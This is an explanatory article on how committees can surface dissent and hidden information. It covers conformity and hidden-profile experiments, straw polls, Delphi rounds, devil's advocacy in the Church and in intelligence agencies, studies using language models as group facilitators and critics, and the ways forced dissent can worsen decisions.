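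Researchers still use and refine the task. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), which studies groups with an AI facilitator, 119 people rated the facts in advance to check that each seemed as good or bad as intended. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) replaces right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous score, which can register partial success. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) uses a hidden profile to study speaking up through a proxy, which might suit members who find it risky to raise a fact themselves. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of AI models also have trouble with the task.

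### What one ally changes

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s deal with a different problem, in which people can see the right answer but don't say it. Each participant joined a group whose other members were secretly working for Asch. The group took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched another in length. People working alone almost never got this wrong, but when everyone else gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about 37 per cent of the time.

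If one other person gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. The error rate also fell, to 9 per cent, when one person gave an answer even further from the truth than the majority's. Most people said what they saw once somebody else broke the agreement, even if that person was wrong.

This is some of the best evidence for having at least one dissenter on a committee, but it gives little support to a ban on unanimous votes. A dissent can encourage others only if it comes while they can still speak, so a token dissent cast after everyone else has voted is too late. Whether dissent works when the dissenter is only playing a role is a separate question. The effect may also be weaker on a real committee, where a member with doubts is rarely as sure as someone comparing two lines of plainly different lengths.

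An ally would not be enough for the hospital committee either. The facts the nurse knows favour the pump, so she is not hiding a vote against it. An ally might make her more willing to mention the quiet alarm, but the committee would still have to combine all six faults.

### Asking for facts before opinions

The experiments suggest that people choose better when they learn all the facts before forming a preference. Students who did so usually chose the best pilot. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, described earlier, people who formed a preference from partial facts and then read the rest hardly ever changed to the right answer. A committee should therefore try to collect what its members know before asking which option they prefer.

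Each member could write down the facts they have, especially any their colleagues are unlikely to know, and the chair could circulate a combined list. The hospital committee would then read about the pump's four advantages and six faults before anyone defended it. People can't always tell which facts only they know, so the chair might ask about particular areas, such as how the pump performs on a ward.

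Several findings support asking members for facts that only they know. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed such facts. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, reports that people mention more of these facts if someone asks them to recall relevant information before the meeting. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams with structured discussions shared more of them.

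The evidence that asking for facts improves decisions is less clear. Coffeng and colleagues had some groups rate every candidate on a list of ten competencies and others give each member a candidate to represent. Of the 21 groups that used either method, 3 chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of the 21 that simply talked. The groups that used a method still believed they had weighed the pros and cons better. The experiment did not test collecting facts before members formed their preferences, which might still help.

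### Taking a first poll

After reading the combined list, members can each record a private judgement before any discussion. Asch found that people conformed much less when they wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud. Private judgements can also be accurate when combined. Collins, in *Group decision making*, cites a crowd that Francis Galton studied in 1907, whose median guess of an ox's weight was 0.8 per cent off.

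That works when people make different mistakes, but in a hidden profile most people go wrong for the same reason. If each student has an 11 per cent chance of preferring the best pilot, a majority in a group of three will prefer that candidate only about 3 per cent of the time. Writing judgements down does not fix the discussion either. The students and the Dutch board members all did so, and most groups with scattered facts still chose wrongly. Written judgements are useful mainly because they show the chair where members disagree and whose reasons the committee needs to hear.

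A committee that wants to use unanimity as a warning sign has to decide whether to poll members before or after the list circulates. An earlier poll gives more independent opinions, but it may fix members' preferences too early. Members are better informed once they have read the list, but a false item on it could mislead them all at once. The later poll is probably better when members have different expertise and the main danger is a missed fact.

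The poll can do harm if it encourages members to settle on the leading option. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 31 groups began with most or all members favouring the same option, and 30 of them chose it. Straw votes worked well in the experiments with coloured balls because a vote could reveal everything a member knew, but others would learn nothing about the alarm or the tubing from the nurse's yes vote.

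The form of the poll may matter too. Academy of Management Insights' *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions* describes an experiment in which 93 groups of students had to identify the most dangerous of three terrorism suspects from scattered facts. Before discussion, members voted for one suspect, ranked all three, or divided ten votes among them.

| Type of first poll | Right suspect in the first poll | Right suspect in the final decision |
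|---|---|---|
| One vote | 6% | 31% |
| Ranking | 7% | 32% |
| Ten votes to divide | 30% | 45% |

Michael Johnson, one of the researchers, thinks dividing votes made people consider the evidence more carefully before they talked. Most of the advantage was already there in the first poll, and discussion then added less than it did in the other groups, which fits his explanation. But with only 31 groups using each method, about three times in ten chance alone would produce a difference in final decisions as large as the one between ranking and dividing votes.

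For a yes-or-no proposal, the equivalent would be for each member to write down the probability that it is sound. Three yes votes might conceal estimates of 55, 60 and 95 per cent, and the chair could start by exploring the doubts behind the two lower ones. To avoid anchoring the discussion, the chair could collect the estimates secretly, ask for the reasons behind the highest and lowest, and reveal the overall result only after members have heard those reasons. This is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but none of them tested it.

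### Delphi rounds

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, members answer a question privately over several rounds, usually in writing. Between rounds, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and members may revise their own. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* recommends a light version to collect independent opinions and protect everyone's chance to contribute.

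Rowe and Wright reviewed the experimental evidence in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of members' separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. Participants in many of the studies made forecasts or numerical estimates, so the results may not carry over to approving or rejecting a proposal.

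How well Delphi handles a hidden profile depends on what the coordinator sends back. If the hospital's coordinator reports only that all three members favour the pump, the members will probably become more confident in the wrong answer. If the summary lists every fault anyone mentioned, each member learns of four new ones, and a second vote could go against the pump.

A Delphi round could also serve as the review under a rule that sends unanimous decisions back to the committee. Members would separately write down the strongest fact they know against the proposal, read each other's answers, and vote again without repeating the discussion. If nobody had anything new to report, the committee could let the second unanimous vote stand.

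## Appointing someone to disagree

If a committee wants to hear objections but its members have none, it can appoint someone to object. This is less risky than a ban, because a unanimous vote still passes the proposal. If a critic restored independent voting in half of the failed meetings of the five-member committee described earlier, and had no other effect, the committee's accuracy would rise from 82.0 to 82.8 per cent. If everyone ignored the critic, accuracy would not change.

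The value of appointing a critic depends on whether people listen. Experiments suggest that an appointed critic is usually better than none, but that people think harder about an objection when a colleague raises it unprompted.

### Attacking a plan or writing a rival one

In devil's advocacy, one person or a small team studies a proposal, lists the assumptions it depends on and argues that they are wrong. The critic does not have to suggest an alternative. The proposal's supporters then answer the criticisms, revise the proposal or drop it. In some versions, the critic also attacks the revision.

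Dialectical inquiry, which became known through a 1969 study by Mason, requires more work. A second team uses the same facts to build a rival plan from assumptions opposed to the first plan's. The two sides debate until they agree which assumptions to keep, then base the final decision on those. Cosier, a management researcher, considered the need for an alternative plan the fundamental difference between the techniques, and thought most of the benefit might be possible without one.

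In the hospital example, a devil's advocate might ask for evidence that the new pump's alarm is loud enough for a busy ward. A team using dialectical inquiry might assume that reliability matters more than price and draw up a plan to buy a different pump. Dialectical inquiry suits a committee choosing a strategy, but a committee that can only say yes or no to a single proposal may have no rival plan to debate.

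Either technique can change which facts come up. Suppose the nurse has to argue against the pump. She mentions both faults she knows and none of the advantages, while her two colleagues still mention each fact they know 40 per cent of the time. On average, the committee will hear 3.6 of the six faults and 2.6 of the four advantages, instead of 2.4 faults and 3.1 advantages. The discussion then favours the right decision, but only if her colleagues take the faults seriously even though they know she was assigned to argue against the pump.

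### What the critic has to beat

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocacy found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

Research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry usually compares them with the "expert" approach, in which staff experts analyse a problem and propose a plan, and the decision maker works from that plan. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* reports an experiment in which participants suggested strategies for a company after receiving an expert's advice, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical inquiry, either in writing or on videotape. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk conclude from earlier studies that both techniques improve on the expert approach.

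This comparison does not show that a committee with an appointed critic decides better than one that simply has a good discussion. Someone who reads a plan and a critique has more to think about than someone who reads only the plan, and a different second document, such as a fuller list of facts, might have helped just as much. Reading a critique by oneself is also quite different from meeting with the critic and then voting.

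*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Results also depended on whether people took an active part in the procedure or only received its output. Fjermestad points out that managers led the process in the field, while the experiments left leadership out. The field studies also have a weakness, because a company that spends days re-examining its strategy might improve it under any procedure. Cosier did not consider the field evidence conclusive.

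Even studies in which groups took an active part often measured something other than whether the decision was correct. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry but took longer to write their plans. The earlier hidden-profile experiments did score decisions as right or wrong, but assigning members an option to argue for did not clearly improve those decisions.

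### The same words from someone told to say them

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that assigning someone to disagree could have the same effect as real disagreement. She tested this in two experiments published in 2001, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier tests that people would favour a low award, and every participant chose less than $150,000. Each participant saw scripted messages. Two of the other three people always appeared to agree with the participant, and the third either agreed as well or argued for high compensation.

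Some participants believed this dissenter was giving an honest opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The dissenter made the same arguments in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers coded each thought as the participant's own or a paraphrase, and by which side it favoured.

People who faced an honest dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Nemeth concludes that the role backfires, but she reports a comparison between the two kinds of dissent, which does not establish that a devil's advocate left people more one-sided than they would have been if nobody had objected.

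People have good reason to discount an appointed critic. In the committee of five, if sound and unsound proposals are equally common, four independent yes votes make a proposal 97 per cent likely to be sound. An honest no from the fifth member lowers this to 93 per cent. If the chair assigned the fifth member to vote no, the figure stays at 97 per cent, because that member would have voted no whatever the evidence. Only the critic's arguments can then give the others a reason to change their minds.

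The second experiment shows that this is not the whole explanation. Groups of four, each including an accomplice who typed from a script, discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In one version, the accomplice simply disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know the accomplice's own view, knew that it was the opposite of the argument, or knew that it matched. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and scored their quality.

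*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that honest dissent did better than all three forms of devil's advocacy. Knowing the critic's own view made no difference. Even a devil's advocate known to believe the argument did not have the same effect as the honest dissenter, although both presented the same evidence. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

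A chair who notices that one member has doubts should therefore probably not make that member the devil's advocate, because the appointment could make the doubts easier to dismiss. A unanimity ban could have a similar effect, since colleagues who know that somebody has to vote no to save the proposal may treat a sincere objection as a token dissent. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Nemeth's result is only indirect evidence for it.

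Neither experiment measured accuracy. An award for pain and suffering has no correct amount, and a long list of solutions may not contain the best one. Nemeth isolated the effect of the role by scripting the same arguments for every version, but a real devil's advocate is mainly supposed to find arguments that nobody else would have made. Her experiments can help a committee choose between kinds of critic, but many committees have to choose between an appointed critic and none.

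### Looking for unwelcome evidence

Groups that have settled on a favourite tend to look for information that supports it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether genuine dissent and a devil's advocate would reduce this tendency. They asked 201 employees and managers for their individual preferences, then formed groups of three in which either all members favoured the same option or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate.

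Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information, and the group's confidence partly explained the difference. A group that feels sure of its choice has little reason to read the case against it. A colleague who sincerely prefers another option gives the group a reason to feel less sure. A devil's advocate would have objected to any choice, so the objection is weaker evidence that the choice is wrong.

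These results are consistent with Schwenk's. Using an appointed critic can be better than relying on an expert's plan without criticism, and still have less effect than a colleague who actually disagrees. How much an appointed critic helps a real committee remains uncertain, because the evidence that critics help comes largely from comparisons with uncriticized expert plans.

The two kinds of dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. They wanted to know whether dissent would stop groups from putting more and more money into a losing option. This tendency was weaker in groups whose members had started with different preferences and also used a devil's advocate. The role may have given members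 with real doubts an occasion to express them. (Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether cutting back was the rational thing to do, so the result is not simply a gain in accuracy.)

A committee would therefore do better to look for someone who already opposes the proposal, inside or outside the committee, before asking a supporter to argue against it. If it finds no one, a devil's advocate is a reasonable second choice, particularly one with time to study the evidence.

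### The Church's promoter of the faith

The name "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church's procedure for declaring saints. Pope Sixtus V created the position in the late sixteenth century, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023). The holder, officially called the promoter of the faith, had to document every possible argument against a candidate. For example, the promoter might argue that all of the candidate's supposed miracles were fraudulent.

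The promoter had a much more demanding job than a committee member who is asked to raise a few objections on the day of the vote. He was a permanent official in a process that could last for decades or even centuries, and he faced an advocate on the other side. Such a critic can uncover new evidence, which Nemeth's scripted critics could not.

In 1983, the Church simplified the process and ended the promoter's traditional role as opponent. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had publicly called her a fraud. Nemeth, writing in Spirituality & Health, sees this as replacing a role-player with an authentic dissenter. The Church decided that Hitchens's argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism still led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, but offers nothing to support this.

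Popes have declared many more saints since 1983, but the increase doesn't show that the old office kept unworthy candidates out. The Church changed other parts of the procedure at the same time, and the popes themselves may have wanted more saints. No one can independently check who deserved to be a saint, so the increase could mean more false approvals or fewer false rejections.

### Israel's review department and the "tenth man"

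In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack that Israeli military intelligence had judged unlikely. The government set up the Agranat Commission to investigate. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, the commission found that the country's leaders had received only one intelligence assessment, the military's. It recommended stronger research at the foreign ministry and independent assessments by the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service.

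The report led to a Review Department inside military intelligence, set up to act as devil's advocate and prevent errors that could cause a missed warning. Its nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that roughly means "the opposite is more likely".

The popular version of this history is the "tenth man" rule. In the 2013 film *World War Z*, an Israeli official explains that if nine people draw the same conclusion from the same information, the tenth has a duty to disagree. That rule resembles a unanimity ban because agreement triggers it. In the documented arrangement, disagreeing is a department's standing job rather than a duty that falls on whoever speaks last. The commission also wanted other agencies to make their own assessments, which could produce genuine disagreement without assigning anyone to disagree.

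Half a century later, despite the department, Israeli intelligence apparently failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023. A permanent devil's advocate does not guarantee that such failures will be avoided, but a single failure cannot show whether the department is useful. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often its challenges changed an assessment, and how many of those changes replaced a wrong assessment with a right one. If it challenged everything, its warnings before a real attack would be hard to tell from its routine objections.

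### An American plan for artificial dissent

US intelligence agencies had also failed to predict the 1973 war. According to Marchio, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger three weeks after the war began that analysts needed an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. In January 1974, Colby's deputy Daniel Graham suggested using a devil's advocate for estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. The critic's view might appear in an annex, labeled as artificial.

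Graham proposed a rule that added an argument to unanimous estimates but left them in force. Even so, most of the senior officials Colby's staff consulted opposed a permanent critic. Some thought playing a role would push the critic towards ever more extreme positions. One asked what policymakers could do with a rival view if the agencies had no reason to think it was right. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for the estimates, pointed out that majorities are only sometimes wrong. But he agreed that near-unanimous papers needed particular care, as did those on which an error could be disastrous.

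The staff study also found that managers generally preferred the options least likely to change anything. The same problem is likely on any committee that lets its chair design the critic's role.

In February 1975, Graham's successor, Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to cause serious harm if wrong. The critic would follow the paper from start to finish and collect dissenting views from other agencies. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

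Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director of central intelligence revived the idea by ordering a "red cell" to think unconventionally, and the Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate position. RAND found that the agencies strongly promoted structured techniques for analysis but had made little effort to assess whether they improved it. In a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, reported in the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, one in three said they never used such techniques. The dissertation's review of published research found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy in general, but this evidence doesn't show what the technique achieved in these agencies.

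### Language models as critics

A language model could do some of the devil's advocate's work. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which human devil's advocates made superficial arguments because they struggled to argue for things they did not believe. A model can produce a fluent objection to almost anything, with no risk to its career. The paper also describes a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a model acting as devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under some conditions.

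The strongest result so far comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They had 138 groups of three use an online chat to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that everyone had and two that nobody else had. The language model GPT-5 followed the conversation and stepped in when it judged that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate if the group was agreeing too quickly. The researchers did not give it the facts about the candidates or tell it which one was best. It wrote to each member privately in some groups and to everyone in others.

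| | No model | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three members chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Privately held facts shared about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The success rate rose from 33 to 57 per cent, but the experiment cannot show how much of the increase the devil's advocate caused. Most participants saw at least one of its challenges, but nearly all also saw a summary, and many received prompts to contribute.

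The measure also counted a two-to-one vote for the best candidate as a failure, because a group succeeded only if all three members voted for that candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the model as without it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last member to join a correct majority, which would not change the decision under majority rule.

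The task was also easier than the hardest hidden profiles, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so groups had a source of disagreement before the model gave any input. A task on which all members lean towards the same wrong candidate would be harder, as Córdova and colleagues note, and that is when a committee most needs a critic.

An earlier experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event with either no facilitator, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o led groups to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly improved decisions. GPT-4o did not act as a critic in this experiment, but the two experiments also used different tasks and models, so the devil's advocate may not be the reason for the better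 result in the newer experiment.

A model might also help a lone dissenter without persuading the majority. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the seniors towards a cautious choice and the junior towards a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors would decide on a bonus. Each group made one decision without a model and one with it. In half the groups, the model posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In the rest, the junior could also secretly send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

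The model's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. The secret channel increased juniors' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied. Overall, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 per cent of the time. Neither choice was objectively correct, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the seniors should have listened more.

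Nemeth's experiments suggest one reason to be wary of the secret channel. The seniors could not tell a colleague's sincere objection from one the model had generated, and may have discounted both. Lee and colleagues warn that relaying messages this way could obscure human dissent. A junior who wants to change the decision may do better to object openly after the model has made disagreement seem normal.

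A little evidence suggests that a model can provide this kind of support. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said of a model acting as devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Asch found that even a mistaken ally made it easier to resist a majority, so the model may not need to be right or sincere to have this effect. But another junior participant saw no point in the extra effort if the outcome would be the same. A better test would use a question with a known answer and give groups the same objection from a model, an appointed member and a colleague who believed it.

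## Recognising when dissent makes decisions worse

Dissent can also damage a decision, as when a disagreement turns into a quarrel or a vote cast only for appearances defeats a sound proposal. A rule that requires dissent will produce harmful objections as well as useful ones, so a chair needs to be able to recognise the harmful ones.

### Disagreeing about the work and disagreeing with each other

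Researchers distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about a team's work, from relationship conflict, which is friction between its members. If the nurse on the hospital committee thinks the new pump's alarm is too quiet and the engineer disagrees, they have a task conflict. They have a relationship conflict if the engineer thinks the nurse objects to everything. Some studies also measure process conflict, over who should do what, and status conflict, over who outranks whom.

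By 2000, management textbooks were teaching that task conflict mostly helps teams. Several meta-analyses have since tested this by combining studies that compared how much conflict teams reported with how well they performed. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) was the first. De Wit, Greer and Jehn published a larger one in 2012, and *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026) is the newest. The table gives the average correlations from these three, with the number of samples in brackets. A negative figure means that teams with more conflict performed worse.

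| Type of conflict | 2003 | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.23 (25) | −0.01 (95) | −0.09 (211) |
| Relationship | −0.22 (24) | −0.16 (80) | −0.28 (204) |
| Process | Not included | −0.15 (24) | −0.33 (40) |
| Status | Not included | Not included | −0.38 (15) |

None of the three found that task conflict is associated with better performance on average. But the results vary widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between task conflict and performance lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80 per cent of settings, so some teams may well benefit.

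These averages are weak evidence about decision quality, because most of the studies measured something else, such as how well a team met its goals, which had a correlation of −0.21 with task conflict. Only eight samples measured decision quality. Their average correlation was 0.19, but the margin of error runs from −0.29 to 0.67, which is compatible with a large benefit or considerable harm.

### Why failing teams may argue more

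The correlations also don't show that conflict caused the poor performance. De Dreu and Weingart point out that every study they included measured conflict instead of creating it, and that failure may start arguments. A team that misses its targets has to reconsider its plans, and its members may blame each other.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose conflict has no effect on performance, and 100 of 200 teams fail for other reasons. If 60 of the failing teams then argue, compared with 40 of the successful ones, the correlation between conflict and performance is −0.20, almost as strong as the 2003 figure.

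The way researchers collect the data matters too. Using the regressions by Yuan and colleagues, the correlation for task conflict is about −0.26 when teams rate their own performance but only −0.08 when the measure comes from somewhere else. Members who are unhappy with their team may give it poor marks for everything. The correlation is about −0.17 when researchers measure conflict and performance at the same time, and −0.03 when they measure performance later. (The difference due to timing disappeared once the analysis allowed for other differences between the studies, but the difference due to self-rating remained.)

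The surveys typically ask how often people disagree about the work, so a team in which one member raised a single well-founded objection could score lower for conflict than a team that argued about everything. A committee needs to know what happens when somebody votes against a particular proposal, which these studies did not examine.

### When the argument becomes personal

Task conflict and relationship conflict tend to occur together, with an average correlation of 0.54 in De Dreu and Weingart's data. The correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.10 in studies where the two types of conflict were weakly linked and −0.35 where they were strongly linked. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern, and it remained after they controlled for other differences.

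One explanation is that people take criticism of their opinion as criticism of themselves and defend the opinion harder. *Task conflict, information processing, and decision-making* (De Wit, Jehn and Scheepers, 2013) reports two experiments that tested this. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, 2013) describes the first, a hidden-profile task in which 82 people each tried to work out which of four suspects had caused a road accident. Each participant's own clues pointed to the wrong suspect. Two colleagues on video then disagreed, calmly named two other wrong suspects and supplied the missing clues, which gave the participant everything needed to identify the guilty driver.

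All participants saw the same videos, but some felt more friction than others. With each extra point on the friction scale, the odds of sticking to the original wrong suspect instead of naming the right one rose about 3.6-fold. People who felt more friction also relied less on their colleagues' clues when explaining their decisions, which accounted for part of the effect.

The first experiment leaves some doubt about whether friction made people hold on to poor first choices, because stubborn people may be more easily irritated. Also, one of the five questions on friction was whether the colleagues' comments had been unhelpful, which is close to asking whether the participant had ignored them. In the second experiment, the researchers created the friction themselves and people again held on to poor first choices, which makes it more likely that friction was the cause.

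A chair can watch for members who respond to a new fact by repeating their first argument, or who start discussing a colleague's motives. It may help to ask each side to restate the best fact the other has offered. If they can't, more debate is unlikely to improve the decision, and the chair could collect the remaining points in writing.

### Giving unequal judges an equal say

A committee may also give too much weight to a dissenter who knows little about the subject. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports an experiment by Mahmoodi, Bahrami and colleagues on this tendency, which they call the equality bias. They paired 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China. In each of 256 rounds, both men judged which of two displays contained a faint target and said how confident they were. When they disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, made the final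 decision.

The better member of each pair was right in about 70 per cent of disagreements but gave way more than 40 per cent of the time. The weaker member, who was right in the other 30 per cent, gave way only about half the time. If neither could tell when the weaker member was right, deferring at these rates would make the pair right in about 52 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent if they always followed the better member.

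The bias persisted when the men could see each other's scores and when they earned money for correct answers. Bahrami suggests that people may want to share responsibility for errors or avoid excluding a partner. *Making better decisions in groups* reports that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, so confidence is also an unreliable guide to ability.

Telling everyone to defer less might make decisions worse. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes earlier research in which testosterone made both the better and the weaker members of pairs less deferential, and the pairs benefited even less from working together.

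These pairs judged faint images without exchanging reasons, so the bias may be larger or smaller on a committee. The bias can also work against a dissenter who knows more than everyone else. Suppose one member of a panel of three is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are each right 60 per cent of the time. If all three judge independently, the majority is right 79 per cent of the time, less often than the expert alone. When the expert disagrees with both colleagues, the expert is right 80 per cent of the time.

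A compromise halfway between two positions is a warning sign if nobody has asked how either side knows what it claims. The chair should ask what each person has read or tested, and how their past judgements on similar questions turned out. Since seeing the scores did not remove the bias towards weighting opinions equally, the committee may also need to let its best-qualified member, or an outside specialist, settle a disputed fact.

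### When a forced vote decides the outcome

Suppose our committee of five is about to approve a sound proposal by three votes to two. If one of the three supporters has agreed to vote no so that the record will show some opposition, the proposal fails by the same margin and the committee makes the wrong decision.

To see how often this might happen, suppose the committee picks one member at random before each decision and makes them vote against their own judgement. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, 309 in every 1,000 decisions would have been correct by three votes to two without the rule. The chosen member belongs to the majority in three-fifths of these, so the rule turns about 185 correct decisions into errors. It also corrects about 79 decisions that would have been wrong by one vote. Accuracy falls from 83.7 to 73.1 per cent.

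A unanimity ban can make decisions worse when members promise a token dissent before they know how the others will vote. A 3–2 vote already includes dissent, so the ban doesn't require anyone to change it.

An appointed critic can cause the same trouble if the role requires them to vote against the proposal. The critic should argue against it but vote according to their own judgement. If one vote decides the outcome, the chair can compare the open vote with the private poll. A member who supported the proposal in the poll but opposed it in the open vote may have changed their mind for a good reason, or may just be following the rule.

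### What delay costs

Disagreement takes time. In the experiment on choosing a pilot, groups that disagreed talked for about 11 minutes longer than like-minded ones. A rule that sends unanimous decisions back for review can delay them by weeks, and most of those proposals may be sound.

In the earlier example with a 5 per cent failure rate, the committee unanimously approved 105 sound proposals and 26 unsound ones. Suppose a review catches half of the unsound proposals and rejects none of the sound ones. The review then delays 105 sound proposals to stop 13 unsound ones. This is worthwhile only if delaying a sound proposal does less than about an eighth of the harm of approving an unsound one. A month's delay to a research grant may meet that condition, but a day's delay in evacuating a town below a failing dam does not.

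The type of work is not a reliable guide to when dissent makes decisions worse. The evidence conflicts even for routine work, where people already know what to do and dissent might waste the most time. De Dreu and Weingart found almost no link between task conflict and performance in production teams (a correlation of 0.04 from four studies), but Yuan and colleagues found the most negative correlation, about −0.34, in production and service teams.

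Waiting can help if members learn something in the meantime. Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024), in *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, modelled large groups of people who gather evidence separately. Those with the strongest initial bias decide first and choose what they already favoured. Those who decide last choose as if they had started without a bias, and do better. But the people in the model keep collecting evidence, whereas a committee that meets again with the same papers may have no new evidence.

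Before postponing a decision, a chair should ask what the committee expects to learn by the next meeting. If nobody can name a test result, a document or a person to consult, the committee will probably just repeat the same discussion.

### When objecting is punished

Groups may penalise a member who keeps disagreeing. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologist Stanley Schachter planted people in newly formed discussion clubs. Members liked the persistent dissenter less than those who agreed, and tended to give that person the less attractive jobs. On a real committee, a dissenter may also face a chair who controls promotions or a sponsor who decides whom to reappoint.

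Punishing a dissenter also affects colleagues who see it, because they may then hide their own doubts. Suppose that fear makes each member of our committee vote yes in 30 per cent of the cases where their evidence points to no. The committee then approves 52 per cent of unsound proposals, compared with 16 per cent when everyone votes honestly, and its accuracy falls from 83.7 to 70.8 per cent. An objection that did not improve the decision at hand could therefore make many later decisions worse if the group punishes it.

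A ban on unanimity may ease the pressure that colleagues put on a dissenter, but it protects the dissenter less from outsiders, who see only the name beside the no vote. Members may leave casting the no vote to whoever has the least power to refuse.

The chair should be suspicious if the same person always dissents, or if members raise doubts only after the meeting. A more systematic check is to compare private polls with open votes over many decisions. If members oppose proposals much more often in private, and discussion doesn't explain the change, they may be afraid to object openly. Publishing vote counts and reasons without names would reduce this risk but make it harder to hold members to account.

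### Making a settled question look open

Outsiders often judge how settled a question is by how much experts appear to disagree. Suppose 98 of 100 qualified engineers think a bridge is unsafe, and a committee invites one speaker from each side. Two engineers picked at random would disagree only about 4 per cent of the time. A listener who doesn't know how the committee chose the speakers could easily conclude that the profession is divided.

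Giving people the true numbers may not fully correct this impression. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts on a panel took each side of various economic questions. Those who also read comments from one expert on each side were less able to tell when experts largely agreed and when they were divided than those who saw only the numbers.

A ban can create the same false impression, because every proposal that passes has at least one recorded opponent. The public may then delay following sound safety advice, or a company may quote the token dissent to argue that the science is uncertain. One warning sign is a dissent that adds no fact or argument but gets as much space in the final report as the case for the decision. The committee should state whether the dissenter actually opposes the proposal and how strong the evidence is on each side.

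### Whether a wrong dissenter still helps

Defenders of dissent may reply that even a wrong objection can be useful, because it makes others look at the question again. Good evidence supports part of this claim. Nemeth found that honest dissent led people to think of more ideas and solutions, and even a mistaken ally helped Asch's participants report what they could already see.

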